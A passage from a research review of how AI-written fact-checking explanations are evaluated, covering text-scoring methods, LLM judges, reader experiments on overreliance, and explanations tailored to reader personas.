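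Narrower questions seem to help annotators agree. Zarharan and colleagues revised their guidelines over three rounds of trial annotation and ended up with seven criteria, including whether an explanation repeats the claim, contradicts itself or contradicts the source. Annotators agreed more than 94% of the time on repetition within an explanation and on extra information, but only 71% of the time on whether something important was missing. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the explanations as repetitive would agree 82% of the time.

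Missing information may be hard to judge because what counts as missing depends on what the reader needs. If an explanation leaves out the line about poorly placed windmills, one annotator may not mind, while another may consider that line the most important sentence in the evidence.

### Restoring hidden citations

When an explanation cites numbered passages, researchers can test whether the citations are in the right places. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, did this for 100 political claims. Their method has three steps:

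1. An LLM writes an explanation that cites the evidence passages by number.
2. The researchers choose one passage and delete every citation of it.
3. Annotators read the claim, verdict, evidence and altered explanation, and mark every sentence that should cite the passage.

If the annotators mark exactly the sentences that originally cited it, F1 is 1. Sixty-eight crowd workers took part, five per claim. Some test questions had no correct sentence to mark, which exposed workers who always marked something.

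Each model wrote from passages chosen either by people or by the model itself. GPT-4's citations were the easiest to restore, with an F1 of 0.74 when it chose the passages and 0.63 when people did. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.5 in both cases, as did a small Llama 2 model, which sometimes copied citation numbers from its instructions. These models are old, and current ones probably cite more accurately.

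Xing and colleagues then gave the same task to software. GPT-4's answers agreed most closely with those of the human annotators (an alpha of 0.65). The other LLMs scored 0.51 to 0.59, and two entailment models scored only 0.34 and 0.29. An entailment model processes each sentence on its own, so it cannot resolve the "it" in "It repays this within three years", whereas an LLM can use the previous sentence.

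The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that human-selected evidence is essential. Human annotators found the opposite for GPT-4's explanations. The conclusion comes from the LLM annotators, which checked every citation, while the human annotators checked one per explanation. When GPT-4 annotated its own explanations, it rated every citation acceptable in 31% of those based on human-selected evidence and 9% of those based on model-selected evidence. But the model selected about five passages and people about three, so explanations based on the model's selections had more chances to fail. The figures also vary greatly with the annotator. For explanations based on human-selected evidence, GPT-3.5 put the share at 66% and a small Mistral model put it at 19%.

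An explanation can cite its evidence perfectly and still misstate it. The windmill explanation changed "could" to "never" when discussing Evidence 1, yet annotators would easily match that sentence to its source.

### Writing for the scorer

Entrants in a competition write for the score that decides it. Galat and Rizoiu describe how CheckThat! computes the scores that put their template in second place. Software splits the generated and human articles into blocks of three sentences, and an entailment model finds the best match for each block in the other article. Hasan and colleagues report that the human articles average 2,105 words, so an entry of 250 to 450 words will leave much of the human article unmatched. For citations, a very small Llama model checks whether the source supports each cited sentence. The score for the share of sources cited does not measure how much the article uses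 each one.

Galat and Rizoiu's program checks sentences with this same small Llama model and the same prompt as the official scorer. On its own, this check raised the citation scores by about 0.03. When they had LLMs write the whole article instead, the mean score fell by 0.026 with one model and 0.070 with a larger one, though they tried this on only 29 and 50 claims. Adding the fact-checker's name to the cited sentences, which a human reader might have found useful, lowered the citation scores because the source pages did not mention that person.

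### Learning a score from ratings

Feher and colleagues trained models to predict people's ratings directly. They collected 2,621 machine-written explanations. Three workers from a pool of 41 crowd workers rated each explanation's overall quality and judged whether it contradicted the article, contradicted itself, included facts that were not in the article, and was convincing. All three workers agreed on 12% to 24% of the explanations, depending on the question. Three people answering a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time.

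To reduce the noise, the researchers kept only workers who agreed with their peers more than 75% of the time on average. ChatGPT broke ties on the three factual questions. The researchers then trained a language model, DeBERTa, on 2,100 explanations and tested it on the other 521. On the factual questions, its best correlation with the cleaned ratings was around 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did only slightly better than chance on convincingness. Its errors in predicting overall quality were about as large as those from always guessing the average, though it ranked the explanations somewhat better than chance.

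This could be useful for detecting contradictions, but it is not a general measure of quality. The 0.7 measures agreement with workers who already agreed with one another and, in some cases, with ChatGPT. The filter may have removed careless workers, but it also removed anyone who consistently wanted something different from an explanation. Xing and colleagues' test questions are a better filter in this respect because they have correct answers.

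### Whether a reader can act on it

Kotonya and Toni's eight properties included being actionable, for example by correcting the claim. *FinGrAct* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2025) scores this property. An LLM splits a false claim into parts and uses the evidence to list each error and its correction. It then checks which of these the explanation contains, and separate software opens any links. An explanation earns up to two points for identifying the errors, two for correcting them and two for links that work, are relevant and support the corrections. The total is rescaled to a range of 0 to 5.

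The windmill explanation would probably score 3.3, with full marks for the error and the correction but none for links. The score might not reflect the change from "could" to "never", because the LLM could misread the claim the same way when it lists the errors.

FinGrAct's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 on 203 explanations. Two general-purpose LLM scoring methods, Prometheus and G-Eval, reached 0.41 and 0.21 with the same access to linked pages. The three human raters agreed unusually well (alpha = 0.86), probably because they were counting errors and corrections and had trained with a video and examples. However, FinGrAct scores the text against a checklist and doesn't measure whether a reader would correct a post or open a link.

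### LLM judges

Many researchers now ask an LLM to rate explanations. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) has GPT-3.5 score them from 1 to 5 for misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. It also checks the misleadingness ratings by comparing the system's verdicts with the correct ones. This would show whether GPT-3.5 had rated explanations of wrong verdicts as not misleading, but not whether it had missed a bad argument for a correct verdict.

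Language-model judges agree moderately with human raters. In *GitSearch* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human raters scored 300 notes of the kind that users add to misleading posts. The correlation between their rankings was 0.45, and the researchers relied on the human ratings for their main conclusions. *Ask or Answer* (2026) reports a higher rank correlation of 0.72 between its judge and the average rating of three PhD students on 100 replies to health misinformation. Agreement was lowest on how well a reply was grounded in the particular user's profile, both between the judge and the students and among the students. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a judge to test explanations for different readers.

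The question put to the judge can matter more than the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why a request was denied, using cases where the researchers could compute whether following the explanation would get the request approved. Three judges gave the reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness in 84% to 89% of cases, but these ratings hardly separated good advice from bad. Given one explanation of each kind, a judge would rate the good one higher 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers instead asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers could tell which judges to trust only because they had the exact answers. Fact-checking explanations have no such answers to check against, but a judge could at least be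 asked something more specific than whether the reasons are correct, such as whether the explanation answers the claim as worded.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* also asks judges a specific question, whether the model's answer is right. Its score averages the judges' accuracy over four groups of answers, divided by whether the answer is right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. A judge that accepts every answer gets 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time. The most accurate models tended to score lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training models on people's preferences may contribute. Judges caught 72% of one model's hardest-to-spot errors in school arithmetic before such training and 60% after it. The judges agreed moderately with 19 undergraduates (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance), but that comparison used competition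 mathematics, not fact-checks.

LLM judges also have known biases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) cites studies of position bias, in which the order of the texts affects the rating, and verbosity bias, in which their length does. It uses two judges from different companies and a human-designed rubric, which should make the results depend less on one model's biases.

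The evidence that judges favour their own writing is mixed. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that G-Eval, which runs on GPT-4, scored 99 of 203 GPT-4 explanations at least two points higher than people did. FinGrAct, which uses a more detailed scoring procedure on the same model, did so for only 17. The researchers call this egocentric bias, but they did not test whether the judges overrated other models' explanations just as much, so the judges may simply score all explanations too high. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, leaving out each judge's own explanations made almost no difference.

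### What an average hides

Nearly all of these studies end with a single average per system. The non-contradiction rankings that Atanasova and colleagues collected illustrate what can get lost (1 is the best rank and 3 the worst):

| Annotator | PolitiFact's summary | Model trained only to explain | Model trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.92 |
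| Third | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Average | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

The three kinds of explanation had similar averages, but two annotators ranked PolitiFact's summary first and the other ranked it last. Three annotators are too few to show whether the one who ranked it last misunderstood the question or represents readers who notice contradictions that others overlook.

An average score could hide disagreement between fact-checkers and the public. If equal numbers of each rated a long, fully sourced explanation, and fact-checkers gave it 5 out of 5 while members of the public gave it 1, its average would be 3, the same as for a text that everyone found mediocre. The average would also change with the proportion of fact-checkers among the raters, even if nobody changed their rating.

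To report results by group, researchers would have to decide on the groups before collecting ratings and have every group rate the same explanations. They would also need far more raters than the three to five that most of the studies above had. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, a study needs about 63 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a single explanation. The raters that the papers describe were usually students or crowd workers, so even a large sample of the same kind would reveal little about fact-checkers.

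If fact-checkers agree with one another but disagree with the public, the two groups probably have different needs. If fact-checkers disagree just as much among themselves, dividing readers by profession explains little of the disagreement. An LLM judge's scores would need to be compared with each group's ratings separately, because a good correlation with the overall average could come entirely from the larger group. Feher and colleagues suggest that future metrics predict the whole spread of opinions instead of the average, and they have the individual ratings needed to try this.

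## How explanations change readers' judgement

Researchers test whether explanations help people judge claims by showing them claims with and without explanations and recording what they decide, because a high score for an explanation's text does not establish that it improves judgement. The main danger they look for is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

### Measuring overreliance

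A reader's overall accuracy can hide overreliance on the system. If the system is right about 90 claims out of 100 and a reader accepts every verdict, the reader scores 90% without judging any of them. Researchers therefore include wrong verdicts on purpose, or look separately at the claims the system got wrong.

The share of wrong verdicts that readers accept is not enough either, because someone who rejects everything would look perfect. A better measure is the difference between two shares:

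gap = share of correct verdicts followed − share of incorrect verdicts followed

The gap is the share of correct verdicts a reader follows minus the share of wrong verdicts they follow. It is 100 points for a reader who follows every correct verdict and no wrong ones, 0 for one who follows every verdict or none, and about 0 for one who decides by coin toss. If an explanation makes readers more willing to follow correct and wrong verdicts by the same amount, both shares rise and the gap stays the same.

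### Adding an explanation to a label

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) showed 180 Americans 12 political headlines, half of them true. A simulated fact-checker labelled each headline true or false. One group of 30 saw only the label. Five other groups of 30 also saw an explanation, which was one of three charts of how much each word had contributed to the label, a set of social media comments, or excerpts from other news articles.

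Participants rated how accurate each headline was, and the researchers scored the ratings from 1 to 4 by how well they matched the facts. People who saw only the label averaged 3.24. Of the three charts, only the one based on SHAP, a Shapley method, led to a significantly better average, at 3.49. People who saw a chart of attention weights averaged 3.21. The researchers had designed all three charts around the same underlying scores, so the difference probably came from the visual design. None of the explanations significantly changed people's willingness to share the headlines.

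Lim and Perrault describe their score as agreement with the fact-checker, but they calculated it as agreement with the facts. The two are the same only if every label from the fact-checker was correct, and without incorrect labels for readers to accept, the experiment could not detect overreliance.

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rate the truthfulness of eight news articles before and after seeing a simulated AI system's rating. The researchers set the system to mislabel two of the eight. A third of the participants saw only the system's rating, another third also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and the rest saw the rating with a short text explanation written by people.

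The AI ratings raised crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, above the system's own 75%, but raised journalists' accuracy only from 88% to 89%. With text explanations, crowdworkers did not differ significantly from journalists, but with highlights, journalists were clearly better. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that text explanations help laypeople but not experts.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The tests for each version compare crowdworkers with journalists, rather than crowdworkers who had a text explanation with those who had only a rating. Each version had only about ten journalists, too few to show that the two groups were equally good, and the journalists had less room to improve. The evidence is stronger that laypeople benefited from the system overall.

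To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the AI rating:

score = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI rating − first rating)

Someone who moves from 20% to 50% after seeing an AI rating of 80% scores 0.5, because they have moved halfway to the AI's rating. Journalists and crowdworkers both moved less towards the wrong ratings than towards the right ones, and journalists resisted the wrong ratings better, but both groups became less accurate on the two mislabelled articles. Schmitt and colleagues also attribute overreliance among crowdworkers to text explanations, but they report the scores by group and type of article, not by type of explanation.

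*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same participants as the earlier paper, so this report counts the two as one experiment. Both papers start with 600 people, exclude 167 and keep 433, and several of their test statistics are identical. The later paper adds participants' written comments. Of those who had seen only the rating, 20.3% asked for an explanation, compared with 10.0% of those shown highlights and 8.3% of those shown text. Its conclusion is also more cautious, stating that explanations did not consistently improve performance.

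### ChatGPT's explanation or ten passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the source material readers would otherwise have to search. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and another saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. A third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs.

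With no help, people were right 59% of the time. The paragraphs raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only one minute with the explanation. On these figures the explanation looks like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict:

| What readers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap |
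|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

The gap can be calculated from the two accuracies because each answer was either true or false. Readers who were right 35% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong must have agreed with it the other 65% of the time. They agreed with it 87% of the time when it was right, so the gap is 22 points. For readers who did not see ChatGPT's verdict, the gap measures how well their own answers would have distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

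By this measure, the explanation alone was the least useful of the four kinds of help. It did well on overall accuracy because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. If *e* is the share of wrong explanations, the table implies:

accuracy with explanation = 0.87(1 − *e*) + 0.35*e* = 0.87 − 0.52*e*

accuracy with paragraphs = 0.79(1 − *e*) + 0.54*e* = 0.79 − 0.25*e*

Readers would be equally accurate with the explanations and the paragraphs when *e* is about 0.30, meaning that about 30% of the explanations are wrong. If half were wrong, readers would be 67% accurate with the paragraphs and 61% with the explanations. If only 5% were wrong, they would be 78% accurate with the paragraphs and 84% with the explanations. Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so readers would probably now be clearly more accurate overall with explanations. But they would not necessarily be better at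 catching the remaining mistakes, and they might check less often if mistakes were rare.

These calculations assume that people behave the same way whatever the error rate. The figures for wrong explanations are also imprecise because each person saw only about four such explanations.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by asking ChatGPT for two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Readers would have to weigh the two themselves. For the windmill claim, one explanation could quote the remark that payback "may be never" in a poor location, and the other could cite the three-year figure for a good site.

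The two-sided explanation raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation would have been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation would have been right. Weighted by ChatGPT's actual error rate, overall accuracy comes to about 69%, lower than with either the single explanation or the ten paragraphs. The two-sided explanation would beat the single one only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 40% of the time.

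Participants most often said that they had compared the strength of the two arguments. Sometimes ChatGPT could not defend the wrong side, so both explanations supported the same answer, which gave readers a strong clue. At other times it invented support for the wrong side. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the argument in favor repeated that he was third, while the argument against correctly put him fifth. Both read well, and a reader without a source could not tell which was right. A stronger model than GPT-3.5 might produce fewer of the obvious failures that helped these readers.

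Showing people the explanation together with the paragraphs also did not significantly improve their accuracy when the explanation was wrong. It was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone. People took 2.7 minutes per claim. With a group of 16, the study could have missed a real improvement of that size.

### Sources and contradictions

Readers in the explanation group who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For one true claim about where an American judge had died and was buried, ChatGPT called the claim false and then gave details that confirmed it.

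In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) noticed in sessions with 16 ChatGPT users that people treated such contradictions as a warning. To study this in a larger experiment, they gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

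Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong answers. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

The finding on links is better supported than the one on contradictions, because Kim and colleagues controlled which answers had links. The contradictions occurred naturally in the chatbots' output, and the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways.

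Links may also work even when readers don't open the sources. Participants in this experiment clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than their content.

### A debate that persuades in both directions

A debate could combine evidence with arguments for both sides and still give readers a verdict. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a debate system called ED2D. Two teams of LLM agents argue over a claim, using passages from Wikipedia, and a panel of LLM judges decides whether it is true. On 448 recent claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, ED2D was right 78% of the time.

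The researchers recruited 200 people and split them into two halves. For the first half they used only claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and for the second half only claims that it had got wrong. Each half had four groups of 25, and each person judged ten true and ten false claims. All participants knew that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and they could earn bonuses for accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy over true and false claims:

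| What readers saw | ED2D right | ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| Snopes article | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% |

Reading ED2D's debate raised people's accuracy by 15 points when its verdict was right and lowered it by 17 when the verdict was wrong. Among people who saw the debate, judgements matched ED2D's verdict 28 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Among people who saw only the claim, the difference was 30 points. The debate therefore made people more likely to adopt ED2D's verdict but no better at telling whether that verdict was right, even though it included arguments for the other side.

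ED2D's mistakes also changed how willing people were to share claims. On a seven-point scale, willingness rose from 3.09 to 3.55 for false claims that ED2D endorsed and fell from 3.95 to 3.07 for true claims that it rejected.

Han and colleagues call the correct debates comparable to expert fact-checks, but this slightly overstates their effect, since Snopes readers were five to eight points more accurate. Adding a Snopes article to a wrong debate undid much of the damage but not all of it. Accuracy rose from 47% to 72%, compared with 82% for people who read only the article. At ED2D's actual error rate of 22%, readers would average about 86% accuracy with or without the debate if they had the article, so the debate would add nothing to a good human fact-check. On claims that nobody has checked yet, the debate would help on balance, with average accuracy of about 73% compared with 65% for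 the claim alone.

The study can't establish how much of this is due to the debate, because no group saw only ED2D's verdict. A bare label might have moved people nearly as far. A system is also rarely wrong about all 20 claims that someone sees. Participants might have grown suspicious, in which case an occasional error by an otherwise reliable system could mislead people even more.

Han and colleagues also had some of the first half judge ten new claims without help. People who had read correct debates scored 75.9%, and people who had seen only claims scored 66.9%. Snopes readers averaged 81.6% across the published results for true and false claims, although the paper gives their total as 78.6%. Reading good explanations may therefore teach people something that lasts at least until the end of the session. The researchers did not report results on this test for people who had read incorrect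 debates.

### Verdicts with the evidence one click away

The experiment by Warren and colleagues, the source of the windmill explanation, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict more cleanly. All 208 participants saw a verdict, a certainty score and two boxes they could click to read the evidence, and only the explanation differed between groups. One group of 69 read explanations of the verdict, another of 70 read explanations of the model's uncertainty written with CLUE, and a control group of 69 read one sentence restating the verdict and the score.

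Everyone saw the same eight claims, four with correct verdicts and four with wrong ones. The explanations always supported the verdict, even when it was wrong. Two of the correct verdicts and two of the wrong ones had a certainty above 50%.

Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers had originally asked whether each claim was true or false, but in the first three pilot sessions people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so they changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The new question is close to the decision a professional fact-checker faces, though the participants were ordinary English speakers from six countries.

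The results for each group were as follows:

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| None (restatement only) | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict or how well they separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The gaps differ by less than three points. People with verdict explanations used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often, as one would expect if the text made the system more persuasive in general, but chance could easily explain differences this small.

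The study does not establish that explanations have no effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a smaller one. The seven-point difference in the use of wrong verdicts between the two kinds of explanation would matter in practice if it were real, but the study was too small to settle whether it was.

Participants in all three groups did much better than chance but still relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The size of the gap may depend on which eight claims the researchers picked. The comparison between groups is more reliable because every group saw the same claims.

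Choosing more research for a correct verdict was not necessarily a mistake, since someone who saw "False" with a certainty of 31% had good reason to hesitate. People responded to the score, using 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But right and wrong verdicts had high scores equally often, so in this experiment the score could not help anyone find the errors. Explaining the uncertainty did not make people respond to it more strongly. The difference in use between high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts was 12 points with uncertainty explanations and 21 points with none, though this contrast was not significant.

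### How heavily participants used the evidence

People did use the evidence. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They also reported which kinds of information had influenced each decision:

| Information used | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
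| AI's verdict | 40.0% | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| AI's certainty | 27.1% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Own knowledge | 19.6% | 15.8% | 25.5% |

Evidence ranked first in every group, although its lead over the explanation was not significant among people who read uncertainty explanations. People seem to have used the explanations in place of reading some of the documents. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations.

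These rates are far above the 10% to 28% that Warren and colleagues give for clicks on links in earlier studies. The researchers suggest three reasons: the evidence was on the same page, the explanations referred to it, and fact-checking may have felt more important than answering questions. The second reason can't be the main one, because the group without explanations opened the most documents. Convenience seems the most likely cause. There were only two documents, the researchers had told participants to consider only the material provided, and opening a box is easier than going to another website. Someone scrolling past a label on a phone would probably open fewer documents.

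Readers who open a document may still judge it poorly. The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants wanted the names, and some tried to guess how trustworthy a source was from its language, its format and above all its statistics. One reported siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page identified a source. A wrong verdict supported by precise figures could mislead readers who judge evidence this way.

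People who trusted the system more used its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and its explanations more (0.26), but used the evidence less (−0.29). Trust may have led people to skip the evidence, but reading the evidence may equally have lowered their trust. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and using the advice within all three groups. Because the groups had similar levels of trust, these conflict with the positive correlation overall. They average −0.29, the same as the figure for evidence, so they may actually be correlations between trust and using the evidence.

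Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's output regardless of the explanation. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure the effect of evidence, because all three groups had it. Measuring it would have required a fourth group with explanations but no evidence. Other experiments give partial answers. Links reduced reliance on Theta's wrong answers, and Snopes articles undid much of the damage from ED2D's wrong debates. Wikipedia paragraphs had a smaller, uncertain effect on ChatGPT's readers, who had to find the relevant sentences in nearly 1,900 words. Evidence probably protects readers best when it is short, independent of the system's argument and easy to open.

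### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what they compare, so their results conflict less than they seem to:

| Experiment | Comparison group saw | Evidence alongside the explanation | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Perrault | Label | None, except that some explanations consisted of comments or excerpts | None |
| Schmitt and colleagues | AI rating | None | 25% |
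| Si and colleagues | Claim only | Ten paragraphs for one group | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | Links with half of the answers | Half |
| Han and colleagues | Claim only | Passages within the debate, Snopes article for one group | None in one half, all in the other |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict, certainty and evidence | Two passages for everyone | Half |

The comparison group may matter most. Si and colleagues and Han and colleagues compared people who were given an explanation with people who saw only the claim, so the large effects they found combine the influence of the verdict and the reasons for it. Warren and colleagues, like Lim and Perrault, gave everyone a verdict and found that the explanation added little. The choice of comparison group could also account for the different results on sharing, because Lim and Perrault's comparison group had already seen a label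 and ED2D's had not.

Access to evidence varied almost as much. Si and colleagues' explanation group had only the text and their own knowledge to judge by, and accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues' participants could open the evidence and used only 36%. The tasks also differed. Si and colleagues' participants had to choose "true" or "false" even if they doubted ChatGPT and didn't know the answer, whereas Warren and colleagues let people ask for more research. That option should reduce overreliance even if people are no better at judging claims.

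The share of wrong verdicts determines how much overreliance lowers overall accuracy. Lim and Perrault used no wrong verdicts, so any increase in agreement counted as an improvement. In the experiments where half the verdicts were wrong, an explanation that increased acceptance of right and wrong verdicts equally would not have improved accuracy. Real systems have error rates between these two. A test with many planted errors may also make people more suspicious than they would be in daily use.

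Which aid ranks higher can depend on the outcome measured. Si and colleagues' explanation did slightly better than the paragraphs on overall accuracy and much better on speed, but much worse on the gap. A platform that wants quick judgements about simple claims could therefore reasonably choose a different tool from a newsroom that must avoid publishing errors.

### Feeling helped and deciding better

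People liked explanations even when their decisions did not improve. Participants who saw verdict explanations rated them 5.12 out of 7 for usefulness, while the control group rated its restatement of the verdict 4.70. On a five-point scale for helpfulness in judging the system's reliability, the scores were 3.88 and 3.32. But the difference between participants' use of right and wrong verdicts was almost the same across groups. Average confidence was 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups.

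People rated explanations of wrong verdicts 4.56 for usefulness across the groups, compared with 5.30 for explanations of right ones, so they noticed some of the problems. But 4.56 is above the middle of the scale, so a developer who saw only that score would not suspect that the verdicts were wrong.

Other experiments also found that explanations improved readers' impressions of a system without clearly improving their judgement. Schmitt and colleagues' participants found the system more useful and easier to understand with explanations, and crowdworkers also trusted it more, but the evidence that explanations made participants more accurate is weak. In the experiment with Theta, explanations made people more confident and more reliant on wrong answers. They also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, perhaps because they already felt sufficiently informed.

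Saving time is a benefit that measures of accuracy and satisfaction don't capture. People who saw verdict explanations opened fewer documents than the control group and still distinguished right from wrong verdicts about as well. If that result holds up, explanations could save the public some reading without making them much worse at judging verdicts. Professionals would save less time, because the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed would open each document anyway.

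Of the three versions, the verdict explanation had the highest average ratings for usefulness and helpfulness, but its readers used more wrong verdicts than readers of the other two. The difference in wrong verdicts used may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who chose a version by its ratings would miss it.

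## How explanations are adapted to a described reader

A fact-checker who wants to see the search terms behind a verdict needs a different explanation from someone scrolling past a meme, and an LLM can write both with little effort. Researchers usually describe the reader in a short written profile called a persona. They either put the persona in the prompt or have the model revise a general explanation until it suits the person described. Most write for the public and base their personas on age, education, politics or personality rather than on what the reader has to decide.

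### Five attributes in a prompt

In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first tests of tailored explanations on people. They built an imitation social media feed that showed each crowdworker five news headlines, each with a button underneath. Clicking the button opened a pop-up that labelled the headline true or false and, in most versions, gave a reason.

The explanations in the first stage were not tailored to the reader. Before seeing the pop-ups, people judged 52% to 56% of headlines correctly. The label alone raised this to 79%, and an explanation by GPT-4 raised it to 94%. A stock sentence saying that an AI model trained on web data had verified or refuted the claim raised it to 91%, even though it gave no facts about the headline. As in Lim and Perrault's experiment, the labels were always correct, so the results can't show whether people overrelied on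 them.

In the second stage, GPT-4 was prompted to write an explanation that would appeal to a reader of a given education, gender, race, age and political outlook, without mentioning the type of reader. One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, the American public health official. The untailored explanation denies the arrest and identifies the post he held. The version for a young, white, conservative man, described in the prompt as "uneducated", contains no fact about Fauci that the reader could check. It states that "there's no evidence", warns about the term "Deep State" and adds, "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate."

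To build the reader profile for each explanation, the researchers asked participants survey questions on social and political issues, and software picked the demographic group most likely to give the same answers. Participants also stated their real attributes, which the researchers used only to check the profiles. An explanation counted as aligned if at least 40% of the attributes in its profile were right. About half of the explanations met this threshold, and none scored above 60%.

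On a four-point scale of helpfulness, aligned explanations averaged 2.90, untailored ones 2.71 and misaligned ones 2.61. (The paper's introduction gives 2.98 for highly aligned explanations, perhaps because it counts only the best matches.) The difference between 2.90 and 2.71 is statistically significant, but a platform would guess wrong about some readers and send them misaligned explanations. If half of the explanations were aligned and half misaligned, the average would be about 2.75, only slightly above the score for untailored ones.

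Gabriel and colleagues also measured accuracy, with 157 participants and 150 claims. Participants who saw aligned explanations were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the others. They call the others' explanations "nonpersonalized" in the results section but describe them as misaligned in the introduction, so the comparison can't show that tailoring beats a general explanation. In the first stage, readers of GPT-4's untailored explanations had scored 94%. This gives no reason to think tailoring helped, though it doesn't prove that tailoring did harm, because the two stages differed in participants and headlines.

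The nine-point difference may also partly reflect who the participants were. All the explanations in the accuracy study addressed a white, conservative man aged 18 to 24, either educated or uneducated, so whether an explanation was aligned depended largely on who read it. People who resemble that profile may differ from others in how well they judge news or how readily they accept a label, whatever explanation they get.

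### Revising a text for a simulated audience

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Rumor Debunking to You*, present a system called MURSE, which revises Chinese explanations of why a rumour is false. It uses 24 profiles that combine two genders, four age groups and three levels of education (two of the profiles describe adolescents with a college degree). One LLM, GLM-4-Air, plays three roles:

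1. The commenter receives a profile and the rumour, with instructions to believe the rumour and comment on it as if on social media.
2. The adviser receives the comment, the evidence, the profile and the current draft, and suggests changes.
3. The editor rewrites the draft along those lines, with the evidence at hand.

Software then scores the new draft for positive tone, informativeness and overlap with the wording of the rumour, where less overlap is better. From the second round on, the loop stops once all three scores have changed little since the previous round (by less than 0.1 for tone, 0.2 for informativeness and 0.05 for overlap). Otherwise it stops after ten rounds, which take two minutes and cost about three US cents. The rule only tests whether the scores have stopped changing, so a poor draft with stable scores would pass, although Pang and colleagues describe the rule as checking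 whether the draft meets their requirements.

The measure of informativeness is doubtful. For a text of *n* tokens, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, it amounts to

*I* = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*d*ₜ | *d*₁ … *d*ₜ₋₁)

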